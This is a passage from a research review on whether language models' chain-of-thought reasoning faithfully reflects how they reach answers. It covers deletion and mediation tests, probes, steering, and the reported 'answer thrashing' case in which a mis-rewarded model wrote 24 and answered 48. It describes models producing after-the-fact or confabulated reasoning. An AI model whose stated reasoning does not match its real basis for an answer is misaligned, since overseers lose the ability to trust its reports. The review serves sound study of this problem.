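To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. They treated a high rate of matching answers as a sign of after-the-fact reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. They concluded that reasoning tends to become less faithful as models become more capable.

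Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found similar trends under some conditions. They also found that the shortcut can mislead, because a weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, even though it hasn't worked out the answer. To correct for this, they divided the share of matching answers by the share of times the model picked the same letter when they shuffled the options.

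The corrected measure correlated closely with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measures faithfulness at all. Some of this correlation may come from the correction itself, since $R^2$ was only 0.025 without it. When the options change order, an accurate model follows the right answer to its new letter, which makes the divisor smaller and the corrected score larger. Bentham and colleagues also suggested that larger models may reach the same answer without writing out the reasoning because its content is already in their weights. That suggestion does not depend on where the correlation comes from.

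In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran a similar check on newer models with 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each model solved a problem with reasoning and then answered it again with only a number. When Mehta sampled one chain of thought per problem, the two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek was right on 98% of the problems with reasoning, so when its two answers differed, the one without reasoning must usually have been wrong.

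Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89% with five chains per problem. The figure is an average over individual chains, so drawing more of them under the same settings should make it more precise without changing it much. Mehta attributes the rise to sampling more chains, but a change in how the experiment ran or how the program extracted the answers seems more likely. The figures from single chains may have the same problem, so they are only a rough guide.

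Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted five kinds of fault into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50–60% and large models' accuracy by much less, while unnecessary extra steps reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by no more than 6%. *Fragile Thoughts* counts a model as robust if it reaches the right answer despite an inserted error, but the test of Lanham and colleagues treats the same behaviour as a sign that the reasoning was after the fact. The answer alone can't show which interpretation is right, but the text after the error can help. If the model openly corrects the error, it has read the faulty sentence and rejected it. If it continues as though the error were true and still gives the right answer, something other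 than the written reasoning probably produced that answer.

The format of the reasoning also affects how much it influences the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied both of Lanham's tests to reasoning that splits a question into smaller ones. Inserted mistakes changed the answer most often in a format called factored decomposition.

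### Separating the effect of the question from the effect of the reasoning

A question can affect a model's answer through the reasoning it leads the model to write, or directly, regardless of that reasoning. *Causal mediation analysis* is a statistical method for separating these two effects. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used it on twelve language models in *Making Reasoning Matter*.

One test starts with a question $X_0$ and the reasoning $R_0$ that a model writes for it. GPT-4 then writes a changed question $X_1$, and a model writes reasoning $R_1$ for it. In one example, $X_0$ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and $R_0$ states that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan the Roman god of fire. $X_1$ replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and $R_1$ states that both are gods of the sea.

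The researchers then mix the parts. $Y_{00}$ is the answer to the original question with its own reasoning, $Y_{01}$ is the answer to the original question with the reasoning for the changed one, and $Y_{10}$ is the answer to the changed question with the original reasoning. The two effects are differences in average accuracy:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Avg}[\text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01})],$$

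$$\text{direct effect} = \text{Avg}[\text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10})].$$

To measure the indirect effect, Paul and colleagues keep the question about Vulcan but give the model the reasoning about Neptune. If the model follows that reasoning and answers "yes", its accuracy falls and the indirect effect is large. To measure the direct effect, they change the question to Neptune and keep the reasoning about Vulcan. They interpret a large direct effect as a sign that the answer depends more on the question than on the reasoning, which makes sense if they mark both answers against the key for the original question.

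The table gives some of their results in percentage points. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, like the one about Poseidon. In the first two rows, each model uses its own reasoning, and in the others it uses reasoning written by GPT-4.

| Model | Writer of the reasoning | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
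| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |

On StrategyQA, the indirect effect for ChatGPT was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. How much a model uses reasoning therefore seems to depend partly on which model wrote it, so a test that supplies reasoning from another source may misjudge how much a model uses its own.

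The chat version of Llama 2 7B followed the reasoning much less than the plain version. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, which the chat version had received, may discourage models from relying on their reasoning. But ChatGPT had received such training too, and its indirect effect on GSM8K was among the largest.

GPT-4 showed a smaller indirect effect on GSM8K because it often treated altered reasoning steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. The formula counts this as a weak effect of reasoning, although the model had processed the steps well enough to detect the errors.

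The use of accuracy causes a further problem for anyone who studies mismatches. If the original answer was wrong, $\text{Acc}(Y_{00})$ is zero for that question. Changing the reasoning can then leave the difference at zero or make it negative, but can never make it positive. An outweighed fact therefore contributes nothing to the indirect effect, even if it moved the model a long way towards the right answer. Replacing accuracy with the answer margin would solve this, since a margin can change while the answer stays wrong. (Paul and colleagues do use raw scores in a training method they propose in the same paper.)

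The indirect effect also cannot exceed the model's original accuracy. Paul and colleagues found that the indirect effect on GSM8K tends to shrink as problems need more steps. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step ones. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful, but models usually get fewer long problems right, so lower accuracy may explain at least some of the fall.

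### Measuring how much the answer depends on each step

All these tests compare a few versions of a text. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure instead how much each step in a chain of thought depends on the steps before it. (This is a different Liu from the first author of the Crystal paper.)

A capable language model first maps the logic of the text. For every step, and for the final answer, it finds a minimal set of earlier steps from which that step follows. This set is the step's *support*. The method then compares what the model under test predicts when it sees different parts of the text. For the answer $Y$, there are two quantities:

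- $D_{2,Y}$ is how much the prediction changes when the supporting steps join the bare question.
- $D_{1,Y}$ is how much it changes again when the rest of the reasoning joins them.

The unfaithfulness of the answer is the share of the total change that comes from outside the support:

$$\text{Unfaith}_Y = \frac{D_{1,Y}}{D_{1,Y} + D_{2,Y}}.$$

The same formula works for any intermediate step, and adding up the quantities over all steps gives a score for the whole text.

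If the anemometer statement is the support for "wind speed", $D_{2,Y}$ is near zero when the model ignores it. But $D_{2,Y}$ measures only the size of a change, so a fact that moves the model towards the right answer and one that moves it equally far away both count as faithful dependence. The measure also starts from the answer the model gave. In a mismatch, that answer may not follow from anything in the text, in which case it has no proper support to measure. Separating ignored facts from outweighed ones still requires the margin shift.

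To check the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B private information and told the model not to mention it. In one version, the information was that an expert considered the model's original answer correct. The answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require combining several facts, while the score for the whole text did not rise. In another version, the information was an outline of the solution. The score for the whole text then rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the fact questions, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on the mathematics problems. The score expected to rise did so in both versions, though sometimes only slightly.

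*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and correctness. It compares the unfaithfulness scores of right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if wrong answers tend to score higher. For Qwen3-30B, delta for the answer's unfaithfulness was −0.12 on both mathematics datasets and 0.25 on the fact questions. For the whole text, the signs were reversed, with 0.19 and 0.15 on mathematics and −0.18 on the fact questions. But unfaithful answers tended to be less certain on every model and dataset.

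One component, $D_{2,Y}$, bears more directly on mismatches. It was higher for Qwen3-30B's wrong answers than for its right ones on all three datasets, with deltas of 0.53, 0.25 and 0.42. The model's answer therefore tended to depend more on the supporting steps when it was wrong, as one would expect if most errors came from using faulty steps rather than ignoring sound ones. The pattern was weaker in other models, and an average over all wrong answers could easily hide a minority of mismatches.

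The researchers also deleted every step that, according to the map, did not lead to the answer. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. So true statements that are merely on topic may often make little difference to the answer.

### Do the tests agree with human judgements?

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they have no certain way to check these tests. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the tests with human judgements. Two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology. The experts looked for signs of after-the-fact reasoning and for reasoning with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

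Shen and colleagues then tried eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful texts. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of unfaithful texts a method finds with the share of the texts it flags that are in fact unfaithful, on a scale from 0 to 100. On algebra problems, adding mistakes scored 66.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 59.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 37.4 and 40.7 for random guessing. Removing steps scored 46.2 and 22.7. Shen and colleagues conclude that such tests work only if the edit affects a step the answer depends on. Most steps in algebra are like this, whereas answers to factual questions often rest on several loosely connected statements.

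The methods that scored best overall used a language model to judge the text, but they weren't the best in every case. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the biology questions, removing steps scored 66.7 and early answering scored 63.2, while the two judges scored 36.7 and 42.5.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the same labels, separating right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfaithful text as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. On wrong answers, none of the automatic measures they tested did detectably better than guessing, though the estimates are imprecise enough to allow for a modest effect. A prompted GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer, reached 0.68 on wrong answers and 0.83 on right ones. The July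 2026 reports that detection fails when models are wrong are based on the result for the automatic measures.

One of the automatic measures was a version of the deletion test. For a text with $T$ steps, it averages how much the probability of the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ changes when each step is missing:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(\hat{a} \mid \text{all steps}) - P(\hat{a} \mid \text{all steps except } i)\right|.$$

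Among right answers, texts that the experts had labelled faithful scored 0.23 on average and unfaithful ones 0.41, even though a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem will recover the answer when a step is missing, which gives it a low score. A model that has built an argument around a particular answer may be less able to recover.

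They found the same reversal in an experiment that did not rely on human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint at the correct answer, and kept the solutions in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. These solutions scored higher than the model's ordinary correct solutions. But the ordinary solutions all came from problems the model could solve without help, so the explanation already predicts low scores for them. The experiment supports the explanation but is weaker as independent evidence that the measure fails.

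The reversal counts less against deletion as a test of influence than as a test of faithfulness, because the experts judged the text and could not see which sentences had affected the answer. If Angdembay and colleagues are right, the deletion score measures how strongly an answer depends on the written steps, and a model can depend strongly on steps it wrote to fit an answer. The formula has two other faults for studying mismatches. It discards the direction of each change, and averaging over all the steps can hide the effect of one important fact. The margin shift for a single fact avoids both faults, but nobody has tested it against these labels.

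## Was the answer settled before the fact was written?

A model may state a correct fact and still answer wrongly because the question alone had already made the wrong answer very likely. On this explanation, the model writes facts because it was instructed or trained to, then gives the answer that was already likely, even when the facts are true and support a different one.

If the answer is settled before the fact is written, researchers should be able to use probes to read it from the model's internal activity before the model writes any reasoning. Changing that activity through steering should also change the answer. The written facts should then either stay much the same and no longer match the answer, or change to fit it and become false. Lanham and colleagues looked for early answers without examining internal activity, by cutting the reasoning short.

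### Probes and steering

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates the list at each layer. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts an outcome from these numbers. Researchers fit the probe to examples with known outcomes, then test it on new ones.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, recorded a model's activations at the last token before its reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They also noted whether the model went on to answer yes or no. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for the two groups:

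$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

*Steering* uses the same direction to change what the model does. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of $w$ to its activations $x$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, whereas steering tests whether changing the activations along $w$ affects the answer. Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so Cox and colleagues also tried equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$.

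### Early answers in small chat models

Cox and colleagues tested five chat models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They randomly assigned the options to A and B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the range across the five models. AUC is another name for AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task, in which the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a subtly wrong version.

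| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms (does a sentence about history contain one?) | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence about sport plausible?) | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction (does a statement about an ordering hold?) | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

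The probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on Anachronisms. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers to logic problems while reasoning. But the pattern doesn't hold across models on Logical Deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the most successful probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least successful one.

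To be relevant to mismatches, a probe has to predict wrong answers. A probe that tracked only the truth would still score well on any model that is usually right. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B got just 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions right, and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. Unless most of the errors were responses that the researchers couldn't parse, the probe must have predicted many of the wrong answers too.

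In the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, which random pushes affected less. Pushing along $w$ flipped the answer in over 50% of cases, but that figure is weaker evidence on its own, because a model reduced to guessing would also get half of its yes-or-no answers wrong, and the random pushes levelled off at about that rate.

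GPT-5-mini then judged whether the steered reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In one logic problem, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, and the question was whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. Gemma 2 2B, steered towards "no", correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest and then answered that the statement was implausible. Cox and colleagues call this fact-answer mismatch *non-entailment*. In other cases, which they call *confabulation*, a model invented support for its new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, turned "Mel finished above Ada" into "Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada had won.

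In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini labelled 20% non-entailment and 23.5% confabulation. Another 54% had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. So steering can produce mismatches, but more often it produced reasoning that was wrong throughout, which looks more like general damage to the reasoning than the effect of an answer settled in advance.

Cox and colleagues kept steering through the whole response, including the answer tokens, so the mismatches have two possible explanations. The steering may have changed an early leaning that persisted through the reasoning, or it may have affected only the choice of the final letter. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) made a similar comparison, using steering towards emotions such as fear in decisions about risk. In several tasks,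 steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering everything, which suggests that much of the influence passed through the reasoning. It is unknown whether that holds for steering towards a particular answer.

### Reasoning models and harder questions

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its probes were considerably less accurate than those of the chat models on every task except Anachronisms. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but note that their steering method may not suit such models.

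*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that in ordinary chat models, reasoning often justified an answer the model had already reached. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning relied heavily on their own reasoning and often changed their answers after it. Other reasoning models showed a mix of the two patterns.

The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests, the mostly recall-based MMLU-Redux and the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond. A simple probe on a single token did no better than chance, so they used one that combines activations from all the text so far. They compared this probe with a language model that read the same text and judged whether the text pointed to an answer yet.

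On MMLU-Redux, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before a reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved gradually. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. One of these responses was to a question about the meaning of "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In another case, the probe's prediction changed when the model took into account that the question was about Python 3.

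Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models' answers were readable earlier on the same questions. Early commitment therefore seems most common on questions easy for the model. The model usually gets those questions right, so early commitment could be very common and still account for few mismatches.

At the other extreme, some tasks have answers that depend on a chain of intermediate results. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, had a model count how often a digit appeared in a sequence and say whether the total was odd or even. Their probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, they found early signs of the answer, but these amounted only to a rough guess.

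Some choices do appear early in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated task flipped no decisions.

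The reasoning usually changed along with the decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language models judged the responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on a label for 58 responses, and 53 of those were labelled as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or intentions to justify the call. In this setting, early commitment would therefore lead the model to invent support for its answer much more often than to state true facts and then give an answer that conflicts with them.

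### A predictable answer may still change

A probe can also predict a model's decision from features of the question, even if the model has not yet decided. One of the tool benchmarks, for example, mixed requests that an available tool could meet with requests that none could, so a probe that only detected whether the tools fitted the request would predict the decision well. *Why2Speak* (2026), in which a model decides whether to intervene, controls for this by also predicting the decision from the text alone. When the model reasoned first, there was little sign of the decision before the reasoning beyond what the text predicted, but the AUC afterwards was 0.976. With reasoning switched off, the AUC at the same point in the prompt was 0.997, against 0.621 for the text alone. A clear signal is expected in that case because the model was about to act.

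A probe may also detect what the model is about to write instead of its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, fitted at the same positions, identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, little better than chance.

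The same researchers found the opposite on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B. The probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention, and it could read the final answer before any option had appeared in the text. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This is direct evidence that a wrong answer can be readable in advance. But the figures average over positions throughout the reasoning, so they don't show that the wrong answers were readable at the start.

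On the Anachronisms task, Cox and colleagues' probes could read the early answers almost perfectly, yet wrong reasoning changed 52–78% of the answers, more than on any other task. The researchers describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them. A model may therefore still use a fact that contradicts its early answer, even when probes can read that answer.

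*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, information about the carried digits was readable throughout the reasoning. But the answer the model would have given if stopped early kept changing, and it usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking probe results against answer margins, later points in the reasoning, and interventions.

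Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the early answering test to track when three reasoning models' answers stop changing. They kept only cases in which reasoning had improved the answer. Typically, the model went from low confidence to its final answer in a single sentence. For Gemma 4 26B, this happened after 13–23% of the reasoning on average, depending on the task, and for GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. Before that point, GPT-OSS 20B often gave other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, that it later dropped.

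Text after the turning point had much less influence on the answer than text before it. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers after the turning point, GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer in 5% of runs, compared with 39% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The later text still had some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. A fact stated late in the reasoning can therefore have little effect on the answer, even if the answer was undecided when the reasoning began.

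### Answers that appear only after reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning often gives models access to new answers, which would be rare if models usually settled on an answer when they read the question. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, with reasoning on and off. For each question they sampled 100 answers in each mode and checked whether at least one was right. All three models found more right answers with reasoning on, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled in some comparisons.

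Most of the questions asked for a single fact, such as who wrote a book, so there was little to work out step by step. Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is extra computation, because each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers, whatever the token is. The other is *factual priming*, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

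A test for the effect of extra computation replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode was not the only source of the gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it. Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from rows of dots in an older model. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, with either the long filler or its own reasoning, which contained no useful facts.

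To test for priming, the researchers gave the model the list of recalled facts with reasoning switched off, and compared the results with those from filler, a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The facts helped considerably more. On the question about the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered with the seventh king when given the filler. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still more than the filler.

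These controls show that stated facts can affect what a model recalls. They also suggest that when the model answers only once, most of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. With its ordinary reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Filler alone achieved about 77% and 87% of the improvement, though the comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary reasoning leave out a few per cent of the questions. The content of the reasoning matters more for finding answers that the model gives only once in many attempts. A model can therefore benefit from reasoning on a question while ignoring the facts stated in that reasoning.

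Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in hundreds of thousands of chains of thought. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. The gap was smaller on SimpleQA-Verified. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different responses to the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with only true facts, then fitted a line to the points. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. Some of these accuracies rest on as few as ten responses, and the random error in such small samples also flattens a fitted line, so the true effect may be smaller.

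The link between false facts and wrong answers does not show which caused which. A false fact may lead a model to a wrong answer, but a model already committed to a wrong answer may also write false facts to support it, as the steered models did. Early commitment is therefore compatible with this link, but it is much harder to reconcile with right answers that a model gives after reasoning and hardly ever gives without it.

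### When early commitment explains a mismatch

Early commitment explains a mismatch well if the same wrong answer was readable before the fact appeared, the answer margin was already strongly negative, and the answer stays wrong when the fact is reworded or made more explicit. None of these studies collected naturally occurring mismatches and made all three checks. The explanation is most plausible for chat models on familiar questions that they answer the same way with or without reasoning, and least plausible for problems like counting digits, where the model has no answer to commit to until it has worked through the problem.

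If a model leans strongly toward an answer before it writes the fact, the fact may have been either ignored or outweighed. Probes and steering do not distinguish these two cases, so measuring the margin shift is still necessary.

The explanation fits Crystal's anemometer answer less well, because Crystal writes its statement in one step and answers in another. Only the text passes between the steps, so any leaning towards "air pressure" had to arise again in the answering step, when the statement was already in the input. InstructGPT wrote the birth dates and its answer about George Atzerodt in one continuous text, so an early leaning could have persisted until it answered.

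Even where early commitment fits, it explains only when the model settled on the wrong answer, not why it favoured that answer. One possible reason is that the model had memorised it in training.

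## Can a learned answer override a fact the model has just stated?

On this explanation, the fact the model has written raises the score of the correct answer, but a wrong answer learned in training still scores higher. This can happen with or without early commitment. The learned answer may be detectable as soon as the model has read the question, or it may score higher than the correct answer only when the model writes its final answer.

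### How the input and learned knowledge combine

A model gives every possible next token a score. Each layer adds its results to a running list of activations, and a last step converts that list into scores. Two kinds of component do most of the adding. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, such as a fact the model has just written. *MLP blocks* work on one token position at a time and hold many of the associations learned in training. Since everything goes into the same list, the score of an answer $a$ is very roughly a sum:

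$$s(a) \approx s_{\text{text}}(a) + s_{\text{learned}}(a).$$

A wrong answer $b$ beats the correct answer $a^{*}$ when its lead from learned knowledge is larger than the correct answer's lead from the text:

$$s_{\text{learned}}(b) - s_{\text{learned}}(a^{*}) > s_{\text{text}}(a^{*}) - s_{\text{text}}(b).$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that Crystal's anemometer statement gave "wind speed" a lead of 3 over "air pressure", while learned associations gave "air pressure" a lead of 5. The answer margin would be 3 − 5 = −2, so the model would answer "air pressure".

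Experiments on models' internal activity broadly support this explanation. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads changes how often a model repeats a false statement from its input instead of the fact it learned. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that also read images. When a picture conflicted with common knowledge, attention strengthened the answer based on the picture, while the MLP blocks strengthened the learned answer.

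Some attention heads mainly retrieve learned facts, but the division is not strict. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a head can switch from favouring the input to favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several interventions don't always add up. The sum therefore describes the idea but can't predict a particular answer.

A model can also fail to give an answer it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) compared two runs in which a model's MLP blocks pushed towards a memorised answer, "4", which was correct. The model answered 4 in the first run and 3 in the second. In the second run, the blocks at layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards 4, but an earlier signal, at layer 19, was weaker than in the first.

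### A memorised 48 and a calculated 24

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the clearest documented case of a learned answer overriding a fact the model had just stated, in excerpts from a training transcript. The problem asked for the area of a triangle, S. The model reached the equation −½S = −12 and wrote S = 48. It then multiplied −12 by −2, wrote "Yes, S = 24", and still gave 48 cm² as its final answer.

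The model then wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident. It stated several times that the answer was 24, once in capitals, but kept returning to 48. At one point it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me". In its response to the user, it correctly explained that multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, then wrongly stated that the area was 48 cm².

The correct answer is 24, but the training process had wrongly given a higher reward for 48. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem, and a reward makes similar responses more likely in future. If the reward depends on the final answer, it can make the model more likely to answer 48 even when its reasoning supports a different answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and reports that it often occurred on problems with wrong labels.

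The stated fact here, "S = 24", is already the answer, so the model had no further inference to make, unlike in the anemometer and Atzerodt cases.

#### What the two tools found

Anthropic examined the transcript with two tools. The first was an *attribution graph*, which shows how *features* influence one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a recognisable idea or action, such as writing a particular number. Using the graph, Anthropic traced the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything.

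The second tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic made it from an early version of Opus 4.6. In the system card's example, the oracle was given the activations from the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its description predicted a rhyme about a rabbit. Given the activations from a token of the geometry problem, the oracle described a classic problem and wrote that "the standard answer is 48".

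The graph is the stronger evidence, because it connects the early feature to the answer. The oracle shows at most that information about 48 was present, and even that is uncertain. Its description of the carrot line contained a misquotation and a guess that the text came from the internet of 2015 to 2020. The oracle also came from the same model family. If the version it was built from had memorised 48, the oracle could have recognised the problem from the activations and supplied the number from its own weights.

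#### How much one transcript can establish

The wrong training reward, the repeated return to 48 and the attribution graph make memorisation the most likely explanation for this transcript. But an attribution graph is based on an approximation of the model, and the system card doesn't report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24. Another check would be to change the problem so that the area was 26 and see whether the model still answered 48, which would show that it was repeating a memorised answer.

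Other things besides learned knowledge may have favoured 48. By the end, the model had written "48" many times, so attention to its own earlier text could also have promoted that number. A memorised answer could have caused the first slip, and each repetition could have made the next one more likely. The graph shows that part of the support for 48 came from the problem statement, but the size of that part isn't given in the published account.

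The case shows that a model can write the correct answer, repeat it and still end with a wrong one. It gives little evidence of how common this is, because Anthropic chose the transcript as an example of unusual behaviour and the incorrect reward gave the model an unusually direct reason to learn the wrong number. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary trial use.

### Similar cases in other system cards

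Anthropic later revised its explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports answer thrashing on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers. Variable names are not labelled right or wrong, so the company concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts and was about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's.

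In most of these episodes, the model recovered and gave the user the correct answer. When it failed, it sometimes returned an empty list instead of an answer. Fact-answer mismatches from this source are therefore rarer than thrashing. The thrashing rate also covers only conflicts that the model visibly struggled with, so it would miss a case where the model wrote 24 once and then answered 48 with no sign of struggle.

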